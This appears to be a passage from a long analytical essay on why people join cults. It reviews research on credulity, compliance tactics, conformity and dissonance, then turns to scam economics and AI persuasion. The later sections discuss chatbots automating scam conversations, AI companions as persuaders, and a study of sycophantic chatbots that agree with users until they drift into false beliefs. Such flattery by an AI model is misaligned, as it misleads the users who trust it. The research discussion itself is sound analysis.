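Education and income are poor measures of how people reason, so psychologists have tried to measure reasoning more directly. One approach draws on research on psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality and may hear voices or hold delusions. Many psychologists think that milder forms of these experiences occur throughout the general population. They call beliefs that resemble delusions "delusional ideation", whether or not the person is ill.

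In 1999, Peters, Day, McKenna and Orbach measured delusional ideation in Hare Krishnas and Druids and compared them with psychiatric in-patients, Christians and people with no religion. Davies, Griffin and Vice summarise the results in *Affective reactions to auditory hallucinations in psychotic, evangelical and control groups*. The Hare Krishnas and Druids scored higher than both the Christians and the non-religious group, and did not differ significantly from the patients. But they were much less distressed by their beliefs than the patients were, and resembled the control groups in that respect.

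A questionnaire of this kind measures what people believe, not how they came to believe it, so high scores don't show that members of these movements will believe anything. A patient who had worked out alone, from the number plates of passing cars, that strangers were sending him messages would get a high score, and so would a devotee who had learned an equally strange idea from teachers and friends she had good reason to trust.

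Christians have also learned to believe in things they cannot see, so their lower scores suggest that religious teaching in general doesn't explain the result. But the difference could still arise because a small movement's teachings sound more like delusions to the people who write questionnaires than a large church's do.

Davies and colleagues studied a more specific experience, hearing a voice when nobody is there. They questioned 18 out-patients with schizophrenia in remission, 29 evangelical Christians and 55 controls. All the patients had heard voices, as had 59 per cent of the evangelicals and 27 per cent of the controls. The evangelicals found the experience most pleasant, followed by the controls and then the patients.

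The evangelicals may have enjoyed their voices because their churches gave them a benign way to understand the experience. Davies and colleagues suggest that evangelical churches may be better than new religious movements at confirming members' beliefs and supporting them, though they admit that the two studies differed too much in their participants and measures to be sure. Hearing voices was common enough among the controls that it can't by itself identify a likely recruit.

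Smith, Riley and Peters (2009) extended this work to the United States in *Schizotypy, delusional ideation and well-being in an American new religious movement population*. They measured well-being alongside delusional ideation and schizotypy, a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of psychosis. Measuring all three together makes sense because the meaning of a high score for unusual beliefs depends on whether the person is contented or frightened.

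### How much evidence is enough

The beads task comes closer to measuring credulity, because it tests how much evidence people want before they decide. The experimenter describes two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, and the other with 15 red and 85 blue. The experimenter then draws beads from one of the jars without revealing which, showing each bead and putting it back. Participants can ask for as many beads as they like before saying which jar it is. Psychologists call it "jumping to conclusions" when someone decides after very few beads, and it is common among people with delusions.

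Lim, Gleeson and Jackson (2012), in *The jumping-to-conclusions bias in new religious movements*, gave the task to Hare Krishna devotees. Patheos' *Hare Krishna devotees are prone to jump to conclusions* (2014) describes the experiment, which compared 25 people with psychosis, 29 devotees from a temple in Melbourne, and a control group of 23 Christians and 40 non-religious people. On average, the controls asked for about seven beads, the devotees for about four and the patients for two.

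Whether four beads is too few depends on how strong the evidence from each bead is. A red bead is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from the mostly red jar, so each red bead multiplies the odds on that jar by 5.7. If the two jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the odds 5.7 to 1 (85 per cent certainty), two make them about 32 to 1 (97 per cent), and three make them about 182 to 1 (99.5 per cent). A blue bead divides the odds by the same amount, so the odds depend only on how many more beads of one colour than the other have been drawn.

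A sensible rule is therefore to wait until one colour leads by a chosen number of beads. Anyone who follows this rule will sometimes need extra beads because the colours cancel out.

| Lead required before deciding | Chance of choosing the right jar | Average number of beads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1 |
| 2 | 97% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 7.1 |

The devotees drew about four beads on average, close to the number a person would need to be right 99.5 per cent of the time. The controls averaged seven, the number needed to be wrong only about once in 6,000 tries. For this jar, the devotees look reasonable and the controls overcautious. Even the patients, who stopped after two beads, would have been 97 per cent sure if both beads were the same colour, though no surer than when they started if the colours differed.

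The average doesn't show how each devotee decided when to stop, and some may have stopped after one bead while others asked for ten. A low average is also not enough to show an error. People make a mistake when they claim to be surer than the evidence allows, or when they stop looking although another look would be easy and being wrong would do serious harm. In the beads task, another look takes a few seconds, and a wrong answer has no consequences. A person who is satisfied with three red beads might still take months to decide whether to give up a career.

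Lim and colleagues also used a harder jar, with 60 beads of one colour and 40 of the other. Three red beads in a row give only 77 per cent certainty with this jar, and passing 97 per cent takes a lead of nine beads, so stopping early is easier to criticise. In two further tests, participants saw positive and negative words about a person and had to decide whether most people liked that person. In all three tests, as with the easier jar, the devotees asked for less evidence than the controls but more than the patients.

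Outsiders can also form opinions about cults on very little evidence. Barker describes a survey in January 1979, two months after the deaths at Jonestown, in which a pollster asked Washington residents about a list of religious movements that included a fictitious one. One in ten said they had heard of the fictitious movement, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it.

A more serious problem is that the Hare Krishna devotees whom Lim and colleagues analysed were prone to delusions, while the controls were not. Either membership or proneness to delusions could therefore explain why the devotees asked for fewer beads. To separate the two, researchers would also need to test devotees who are not prone to delusions and non-members who are. If delusion-prone members and non-members asked for equally few beads, membership would not explain the devotees' result.

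The Patheos article suggests that jumping to conclusions probably explains why devotees are attracted to such movements. The experiment can't support that because it tested 29 people in one city who were already devotees, so at most it describes some members of a movement.

### Before joining or after

If devotees do decide on less evidence than other people, they may have joined for that reason, or years among people who discourage doubt may have made them quicker to decide. Hastier devotees may also have been more willing to take a psychologist's tests, which would make devotees in general look hastier than they are.

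Testing current members also leaves out the recruits who left. More than half of Barker's joiners had left within two years, so a researcher who tests five-year members will miss most of the people the movement recruited. If doubters leave sooner, the remaining members will seem more credulous than the recruits as a whole were, even if nobody's reasoning has changed.

Membership can change how people feel, or at least how they say they feel. In *The "Moonies"* (1979), Galanter and colleagues reported that a representative sample of 237 Unification Church members scored lower on psychological well-being than people of the same age and sex, but recalled much greater distress before they converted. If they remembered correctly, testing them as members would understate how unhappy they had been as recruits. But Barker notes in a review that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective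 over time.

The way around this is to test people when they first arrive. *Impatient for Paradise* (McIlwain, 1990), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, compared people who had just made contact with three Eastern movements with a therapy group, students, members of the general public and a Western religious movement, 160 people in all. The questionnaires took three hours, and the leader of the Western movement didn't want to burden newcomers with them, so its participants were established members.

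The people approaching the Eastern movements were lonelier than the control groups and had been through more upheaval in the previous year. The people in therapy had similar troubles. Trouble and loneliness may therefore lead people to seek help without determining whether they go to a therapist or a guru.

The Eastern groups did differ in other traits. They were more unconventional and somewhat impulsive, and they scored high on absorption, the tendency to become immersed in an experience. They were also inclined to challenge conventional authority, which would be unexpected in obedient people. Their most distinctive trait was that they already held Eastern spiritual beliefs that matched the movement's. McIlwain concluded that such people were probably interested and willing, and that recruitment was unlikely to be entirely the movement's doing.

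The thesis is better evidence about recruits than any test of established members. It supports part of each popular explanation, since people came at a bad time in their lives and also differed from others in lasting ways. But impulsiveness is the only one of those lasting traits that is much like credulity. The thesis also describes people who made contact with a group, who may not have joined it, and about nine in ten people at Barker's workshops never joined. Someone who shares a group's outlook can still be deceived, because the group can attract them with those beliefs and hide what it will ask of them.

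The finding about matching beliefs might not apply to AI, because a chatbot can adapt what it says to almost any outlook, while a movement with a fixed doctrine has to find people whose outlook already fits it. Prior beliefs may therefore do much less to limit who is open to a chatbot's influence.

### What former members can tell us

Former members can describe recruitment more freely than current ones, but researchers have rarely been able to choose them at random. Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, warns that even a study of many groups may include some that are not really cults, or may have too many people from the most destructive ones. He thought the results of any one study could only be suggestive about cult members in general.

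Langone later compared two surveys that show how much the choice of participants matters. Conway, Siegelman and Coggins published one in 1986, and Langone published the other in 1992. Both used snowball sampling, in which participants pass the questionnaire on to people they know.

| | Conway, Siegelman and Coggins | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Former members | 426 | About 300 |
| Groups they had left | 48 | 101 |
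| Share from the five largest groups | 76% | 33% |
| Share from the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Share who had been through deprogramming | 70% | 13% |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

The survey covered people from forty-eight groups, but nearly half of them had left a single church. That church recruited students, which helps to explain the lower age at joining. Many of its American recruits had gone through its centre at Booneville in California, where the methods were unusually systematic and effective. Langone thought that Booneville fitted the idea of brainwashing far better than any other group did, and that some British members regarded their American counterparts as fanatics.

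In the 1970s and 1980s, parents and counsellors met so many people from the Unification Church that many came to think all cults were like it. Langone used to complain about this "Moonification" of the subject. Opinions changed as former Moonies became fewer and older people began to appear who had left a wide variety of groups on their own. Langone's sample is more varied, but it wasn't random either, and it probably still missed people who left a group without wanting to discuss it.

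As Barker noted, how people left also affects what they say. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* describes 66 former members, about a third of whom had serious emotional problems after leaving. An average of nearly four years after they left, they seemed settled, and most still felt some loyalty to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed took a more negative view and had coerced other members into leaving. Most people in the 1986 survey had also been deprogrammed, so their accounts of being easily fooled, though possibly accurate, are poor evidence that recruits in general were more credulous than other people.

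## Laboratory experiments on the techniques recruiters use

Since the 1950s, social psychologists have run randomised experiments on most of the tactics that Singer and others attribute to cults, though usually on students and without cults in mind. Other laboratories have repeated the best-known experiments, and some of the effects shrank or disappeared.

### Small requests before large ones

A recruiter may begin with a trivial request because people like to act consistently with what they have already done. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic test in 1966. They telephoned some housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked these women, and others they had not called before, whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their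 cupboards and listing what was there. About 53 per cent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22 per cent of the others.

In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. When asked outright, 17 per cent of people agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier been asked to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* notes that the second group includes people who refused the small sign. This makes the comparison fairer, because excluding them would have left an unusually obliging group.

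The usual explanation is that people see themselves doing a small favour and conclude that they are helpful. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski doubted that one more small favour would change how people see themselves much, because they get several requests a day and turn some of them down.

Nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct repeat in Ukraine and Poland. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either. Reviews that pool many studies put the average correlation between the first request and later agreement at about 0.16. If half of all the people asked said yes, that would mean about 58 per cent with a small first request and 42 per cent without one. Those extra 16 people in 100 would still be useful to a recruiter, but the difference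 is much smaller than in the original experiment, where the figures were 76 and 17 per cent.

### Favours and flattery

Love-bombing is supposed to work because people tend to return favours and find it hard to refuse someone they like. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, a student working for the experimenter brought some participants a Coca-Cola and later asked all of them to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received the drink bought about twice as many tickets as those who had not.

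Reciprocity may also apply to concessions. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Nearly everyone refused. The experimenters then asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on a single two-hour trip to the zoo, and half agreed. When the zoo trip was the only request, 17 per cent agreed.

This technique has held up better than the small first request. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes how researchers asked 410 people at the University of Cologne the same questions 45 years later and found much the same pattern. About 51 per cent agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 34 per cent of a comparison group. But a review of earlier studies found that the technique makes people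 more likely to say yes without making them significantly more likely to turn up, which is what a workshop leader needs them to do.

A 1996 review of 69 studies found that people who ingratiate themselves, for example by flattery, become better liked but don't reliably get what they want. Flattery also tends to backfire when the other person sees through it. The sense of owing a favour fades, and one experiment found it much weaker after a week. Love-bombing might therefore need constant renewal, which would fit with the Unification Church's hosts staying with their guests all weekend. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned newcomers to a supper with or without love-bombing, so these experiments support only some of its components.

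### Agreeing with the group

In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch sat one student among six to eight others and had each of them say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students he tested gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of those trials, although people working alone hardly ever made a mistake. Some students never went along with the group.

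Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid people for correct answers. On political questions, such as whether the Swiss government should have more power, people went along with the group 38 per cent of the time. An earlier analysis of 44 close repeats of the experiment had found an average error rate of 25 per cent, so conformity is one of the better-replicated findings in this literature.

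Franzen and Mader also measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was convincingly related to conformity. This counts against the idea that group pressure works mainly on a few weak-minded people, at least when five strangers apply the pressure on a question about lines.

People who give the group's answer aloud may not believe it. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Daniel Mallinson and Peter Hatemi came closer to measuring belief. They asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue before and after a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes. Of the people who took part in a discussion, 38 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information that contradicted it. The sample was small, but the setting was much more like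 a workshop than an experiment in which people judge the lengths of lines.

When just one other person in Asch's group disagreed with the majority, errors fell sharply, to between 5 and 10 per cent. This would explain why the leaders Galanter watched put enough members in each discussion group to prevent dissent.

### Arguing for something you don't believe

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as "this is dull" and "I just told someone it is fun". Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people relieve the discomfort by changing whichever thought is easier to change. On this theory, a guest who praises the group out of politeness may come to believe the praise.

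In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do tedious tasks for an hour, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, students rated the tasks from −5 to +5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among students who had told no lie. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify the lie, but students paid $1 had to persuade themselves that they had meant it.

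Later researchers usually varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they were free to refuse and just telling the others to do it. If dissonance theory is right, the students who felt free should change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. One such experiment, in 1983, had only ten students in each group and found an effect more than five times the typical size in social psychology.

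In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the essays argued for higher tuition fees. A third group wrote about a neutral topic.

| Average score | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, instructed to | Neutral essay |
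|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but did not change their opinions. Writing an essay in favour of the policy left students about half a point more favourable to it than those who had written about something else, though on average they still opposed it.

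The essay may have worked through dissonance, since the students who wrote against their own views did feel more conflicted. They may also have thought of an argument or two that they found convincing. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) describes this study as the largest attempt by many laboratories to repeat the method. The study's results give no support to the idea that a recruiter gains by making guests feel that they chose freely, but they do suggest that asking a guest to make the case for the group would shift the guest's opinion a little.

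### A hard way in

Some groups make joining unpleasant. People who have suffered for something may overvalue it because they don't want to have suffered for nothing, a tendency psychologists call effort justification. Aronson and Mills tested this in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959) with 63 college women who had volunteered to join discussions about the psychology of sex. One group had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. A second group read milder words, and a third read nothing.

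All the women then listened to a discussion by the group they thought they had joined. Aronson and Mills had made it as boring as they could, with halting remarks about the sexual behaviour of animals. The women who had the embarrassing initiation rated the discussion 97.6 points on average, compared with 81.8 after the mild initiation and 80.2 after none.

The women might have liked the group more because the embarrassing passages excited them, or because they were relieved when the dull discussion began. To rule out such explanations, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson used electric shocks in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). Stronger shocks made people like the group more when they had to take the shocks to join it, but not when they were told the shocks were part of a separate experiment.

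A later replication by Kamau (2012), *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, complicates the explanation. Kamau put 70 people through a severe or a mild initiation, then rewarded about half of them for completing it. Dissonance theory predicts that a reward should weaken people's bond with the group, because it gives them an outside reason for their trouble, but the rewarded participants identified more with the group. Cults that welcome a new member warmly after an ordeal may be relying on the welcome as much as the ordeal to build that bond.

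These studies were small, and nobody seems to have repeated the initiation experiment on the scale of the essay study. Better evidence might come from groups that already have harsh initiations, so *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* turns to studies that followed students through fraternity hazing and to natural experiments with military conscription.

### Too tired or frightened to think

Cults are known for keeping recruits busy all day and short of sleep. The psychologist Robert Baron (2001), in *Arousal, Capacity, and Intense Indoctrination*, argued that exhaustion and strong emotion use up the attention a person needs to find flaws in an argument. The person then relies on shortcuts, such as how confident the speaker seems or how loudly the audience claps. Baron divided indoctrination into four stages. First the group isolates and tires the recruit. The recruit then goes along with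 small demands, begins to accept the beliefs, and finally defends them against anyone who challenges them.

People are hard to frighten in a laboratory because they know the experimenter won't harm them. Baron and colleagues therefore went to a student dental clinic, where patients had to hear a graphic description of their treatment anyway. Some patients, chosen at random, heard the description a few minutes before listening to a deliberately flawed argument accompanied by an enthusiastic audience. The others heard the description only after they had reacted to the argument. The frightened patients found the argument more persuasive. Other researchers got similar results with anger and fear of crime on campus, but not with sadness.

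Stress may also make people conform more, and high stakes don't always reduce conformity. Money made people conform less in Bern, where the lines were fairly easy to judge. When Baron and colleagues used a harder task, on which people made mistakes 28 per cent of the time, raising the stakes made them follow the group more. Most people would find it harder to judge whether a teacher is enlightened than to compare two lines, so caring about the answer may lead them to trust the group.

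There is less evidence on fatigue itself. Most of the experiments Baron reviewed used fear, anger, exercise, noise or time pressure, and the claim about lost sleep and poor food is an extrapolation from them. Opinions that people form without much thought also tend to be easy to reverse. Baron answered that recruits stay tired and surrounded by believers, so they never get quiet time to reconsider. That is plausible, but a study of dental clinic patients can't test it, because they go home the same afternoon.

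Baron also described how Chinese captors largely failed to indoctrinate several thousand American prisoners during the Korean War. Only 21 refused to go home. Most accounts attribute this to the support prisoners gave each other, such as crossing their fingers during public confessions. This fits the finding that a single ally helps people resist pressure from a group.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

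The most famous evidence for dissonance in a cult came from fieldwork. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the most committed followers kept their faith after the saucers failed to arrive. These followers had previously avoided publicity, but now they began trying to convert people. The researchers argued that winning converts helped the believers feel they had been right.

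Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that its central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the deadline. Martin's most important follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had sent announcements to magazines and lost his job for promoting her teachings. The researchers' notes from before the deadline also describe members trying hard to persuade some visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the deadline. By 1955 Martin was telling a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up.

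The researchers also influenced the events they were supposed to be observing. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When no saucer came, Riecken scoffed at her first attempt to explain why, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead gave him a speech about faith. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin then wrote the message that God had called off the flood. Another observer had won the group's trust by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation.

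Kelly's case against the claim about recruiting is strong. Researchers had already struggled to find the same pattern elsewhere, and failed prophecies made Jehovah's Witnesses recruit less. Kelly's claim that everyone stopped believing is harder to establish. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted, and relies partly on their later silence about the prophecy. The couple and Martin kept believing in messages from space, though Kelly rightly says that this is different from believing in the flood.

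Scholars also disagree about whether other groups survive failed prophecies. Baron cites a 1962 study of a doomsday group as an example of loyalty that survived, while Kelly cites the same study as a failure to replicate Festinger. Both readings can be partly right if members kept their faith but didn't try to spread it. In 1999, Lorne Dawson reviewed such cases and concluded that many groups survive. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than defunct ones, and that some of the supposed survivors had collapsed.

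Dissonance theory doesn't depend on Martin's group, and the laboratory experiments have to be judged separately. One piece of the archive even supports a more modest version of the idea. In his speech to Riecken, Laughead said that he had given up just about everything, and added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken had prompted the speech, but Laughead really had lost his job.

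### From a free dinner to full-time membership

Laughead's remark is close to the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki's idea of exit costs. In 1998 Zablocki proposed that persuasion and control operate after recruitment, when a group keeps its members by making it harder and harder to leave.

Colin is 24 and has just moved to a new city to train as a surveyor. Someone he meets at a launderette invites him to a free dinner, where people laugh at his jokes and ask about his work. He feels he owes them something, so he agrees to help wash the dishes the following Wednesday. If he stopped going now, he would lose only a free meal.

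A month later he goes on a weekend retreat, where he sleeps five hours a night. After twenty people in turn describe the peace they felt during meditation, he says he felt it too. On Sunday the leader asks him to tell some newcomers why the group matters, and he finds that he can. By now he sees hardly anyone outside the group, so he would lose his friends if he left.

When the lease on his flat runs out, he moves into the group's house. He brings in a colleague, which would make it embarrassing to change his mind. In the autumn the group needs a full-time driver, and he gives up his training to do it. If he left now, he would lose his home, his income and his friends, and could no longer believe he had spent the year well.

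If the leader had asked for all of this at the first dinner, Colin would have gone home, but he never faced that choice. By autumn he could no longer return to the life he had in January, so he was comparing life as a driver with being alone and homeless. Each decision could be reasonable given the one before it, so the prospect of losing so much by leaving can trap even someone who reasons well. Unlike someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, Colin would keep a home and company by staying.

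The sociologist Janja Lalich added that a group changes what its members can imagine doing. Her term, bounded choice, builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people choose sensibly within the limits of what they know. A closed group already has an answer for every doubt. If Colin feels miserable, the others tell him that this shows how much he still needs to meditate. He can walk out at any time, but to him that would mean abandoning the most important work in the world, so staying seems like the only decent choice even though it looks irrational to an outsider.

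Both ideas better explain why people stay than why they join, and neither implies that leaving is impossible. Most of the joiners Barker counted soon left, so what they lost by leaving was often bearable.

No experiment has tested anything close to Colin's year. Most last an hour or less, and participants know they can go home. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had higher stakes than most. He told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, increasing by 15 volts each time, and 26 of the 40 people in his best-known version continued to 450 volts. The small steps may have made people more likely to continue, since someone who has given 150 volts has little reason to refuse to give 165. But Milgram didn't test this by asking a comparison group to start at 450 volts.

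Experimenters usually study one step at a time, so they could underestimate the effect of a whole sequence. Suppose six steps lie between a free dinner and full-time membership, and 70 per cent of people accept each one, so that about 12 per cent reach the end. If a technique raised acceptance to 80 per cent at every step, about 26 per cent would reach the end, more than doubling the number of full-time members. This assumes the technique works as well when a recruit is deciding whether to give up a career as when deciding whether to wash up, which nobody has tested.

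## Theoretical models of targeting and of growing belief

Each step from a free dinner to full-time membership also takes work. Someone has to cook, drive, listen and stay up late with guests, most of whom will leave and not return. A recruiter with limited time has to choose whom to court, and a simple calculation predicts how that choice changes when software does the listening.

### Whom it pays to approach

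Suppose a group spends $2,000 courting each newcomer and gains $20,000 from each one who joins (both figures are invented). Courting someone is profitable on average when their chance of joining is greater than the cost divided by the gain, which here is 10 per cent. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $2, this threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000.

Poorer people also become worth approaching when courtship costs less. If one in ten people courted joins, the group needs to gain more than $20,000 from each recruit when courtship costs $2,000 per person, but only more than $20 when it costs $2.

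Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, applied this kind of reasoning to emails that promise a share of a West African fortune. In one online catalogue, 51 per cent of these emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent named another West African country. This seems foolish, because many people associate Nigeria with scams and the scammers could claim to be from anywhere.

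Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, while corresponding with the people who reply takes a lot of work. The scammer loses money on everyone who writes back for a while and then recognises the scam. An outlandish email puts most of these people off at the start and leaves the most credulous. A more plausible email would attract more people who would eventually pay, but it would also attract so many who wouldn't that the scammer would earn less.

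To work out how selective a scammer should be, Herley imagined one who scores people on how likely they seem to pay. Given one person who would pay and one who would not, the scammer gives the one who would pay the higher score 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the most profitable strategy when each victim is worth $20,000. Its first row matches an example of Herley's, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

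| Cost of following up one person | People who would pay | Share of payers pursued | Share of non-payers pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 10 | 82% | 18% |
| $2,000 | 1 in 100 | 34% | 1.3% |
| $2 | 1 in 10 | Nearly all | 99.8% |
| $2 | 1 in 100 | Nearly all | 95% |

When follow-up takes a lot of work and victims are rare, the scammer does best by ignoring two-thirds of the people who would have paid, because they look too much like people who wouldn't. The scammer has hardly any reason to be selective when follow-up takes little work.

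This also weakens a defence that Herley suggested, which is to waste scammers' time with people who pretend to be interested. These decoys make real victims harder to find, and Herley calculated that making victims ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of 1,000. But a program that can chat for pennies loses very little by talking to decoys.

Herley assumed that the people who pay are credulous and did not study them. A flyingpenguin blog post with the same title as his paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, objected that victims are often good at judging risk, giving a banker and a former intelligence agent as examples. It argued that confidence in their own judgement leads them to dismiss warnings from friends and banks. Herley's economic argument still holds, because a scammer needs people who will pay, whatever their reason. An outlandish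 email could select for desperation or overconfidence as well as credulity.

People who have worked for scammers provide better evidence that scammers filter their targets. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which workers befriend or court strangers online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. Many of the workers are victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff chatted with targets. Workers dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts, and concentrated on those who seemed lonely, responsive and trusting.

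Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *LLMs and Phishing*, predicted that chatbots would widen the pool of victims, because scammers who no longer have to limit how many people they talk to can use subtler stories that fool more of them. These conversations are now cheap. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had AI systems play both seller and buyer in a scam that offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each. If each victim paid $35, the smaller of the two fees sellers could request, a scammer would cover the cost of the conversations if about one buyer in 2,300 paid. This estimate leaves out the cost of fake accounts and the risk of arrest, and simulated buyers can't show how many real ones would pay.

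Long scams are harder to automate. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than having AI do the whole job, although all 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work. Senior staff, whose time is scarce, handled the last stage, in which victims hand over large sums. A gang could therefore let software talk to everyone and send senior staff only the people who had come to trust it. The filtering would then happen during the conversation instead of in the first email, and the people who lost money might be just as trusting as before.

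Software may also be better than people at winning trust. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, a human and an AI system posing as one. At the end, 46 per cent (about ten people) installed an app that the AI recommended, and 18 per cent (about four) installed a different app that the human recommended. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

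Cults fit Herley's model less well. In the 1970s, Unification Church recruiters in California hid which group they belonged to, while the scammers Herley describes say openly that they are from Nigeria. One explanation is that the recruiters' hosts were members, so the church could easily spend their time on people who might not join. Another is that Herley's model treats each person as someone who either will or won't pay, but a workshop is meant to change people's minds. A recruiter who expects to change minds has less reason to put anyone off at the start.

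Some persuaders may not need unusually susceptible people. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves faster to keep the public almost evenly split, because an even split lets it change the majority by persuading only a few people.

### Why people might be hard to fool

Barnes (2021) argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so natural selection should have removed any weakness that strangers could easily exploit.

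Barnes finds some support for this in politics. Canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Attempts at extreme manipulation, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, also had little success, though Barnes adds that MKUltra may not have been well run.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a fuller case that people are not gullible. He argues that people would have stopped listening to others if doing so had usually left them worse off. They therefore compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider the speaker's competence and possible reasons to mislead them. On this view, propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they already want to hear, and many people who profess a strange belief never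 act on it.

Mercier also rejects the idea that exhausted or distracted people will believe anything. He expects people who can't think properly to fall back on their existing beliefs and reject new ones. This conflicts with Baron's experiment at the dental clinic, where frightened patients found a flawed argument more persuasive. But the patients only gave their opinions of an argument, and Mercier's claim is more plausible when accepting a belief would mean giving something up.

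Barnes is more worried about AI because mass persuasion may have failed for lack of time. A canvasser gets only a few minutes with each voter. Barnes thinks that friends and partners, who have years, probably influence people's views much more than campaigns do, but nobody has been able to give millions of people that much personal attention. AI companions, tutors and assistants could. In one of Barnes's scenarios, a person becomes attached over several months to an AI companion whose opinions its controller can choose, and the companion influences them as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.

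Temporary persuasion can be enough if the person trusts the persuader above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. Barnes suggests that cults may work partly this way. Some neurological conditions leave people convinced that impostors have replaced their families, so our sense of whom to trust may be unusually easy to disturb. The comparison with these conditions is speculative, but the emphasis on trust fits the early Unification Church converts, who became attached to Miss Lee while they still doubted her doctrine.

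An AI assistant can win trust by being useful. If it is right about train times and tax forms, which users can check, they have good reason to believe it on questions they can't check. This is a problem for Mercier's argument, because these users have done what he says people do: they have considered the speaker's record and found no obvious motive to lie. But a system trained on approval may be least reliable when the user badly wants a particular answer, and users can't learn this from its record on train times.

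*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the amount of information it gives in each conversation. People who respond to information are not necessarily gullible, but it is unclear whether they can reject the false claims among so many.

### How flattery can mislead a perfect reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a chatbot that only tries to agree with the user could mislead someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. Unlike scammers and propagandists, this chatbot has no particular belief to promote.

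Their model concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Suppose that vaccines are safe, and that the user starts out undecided, giving this a 50 per cent chance. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

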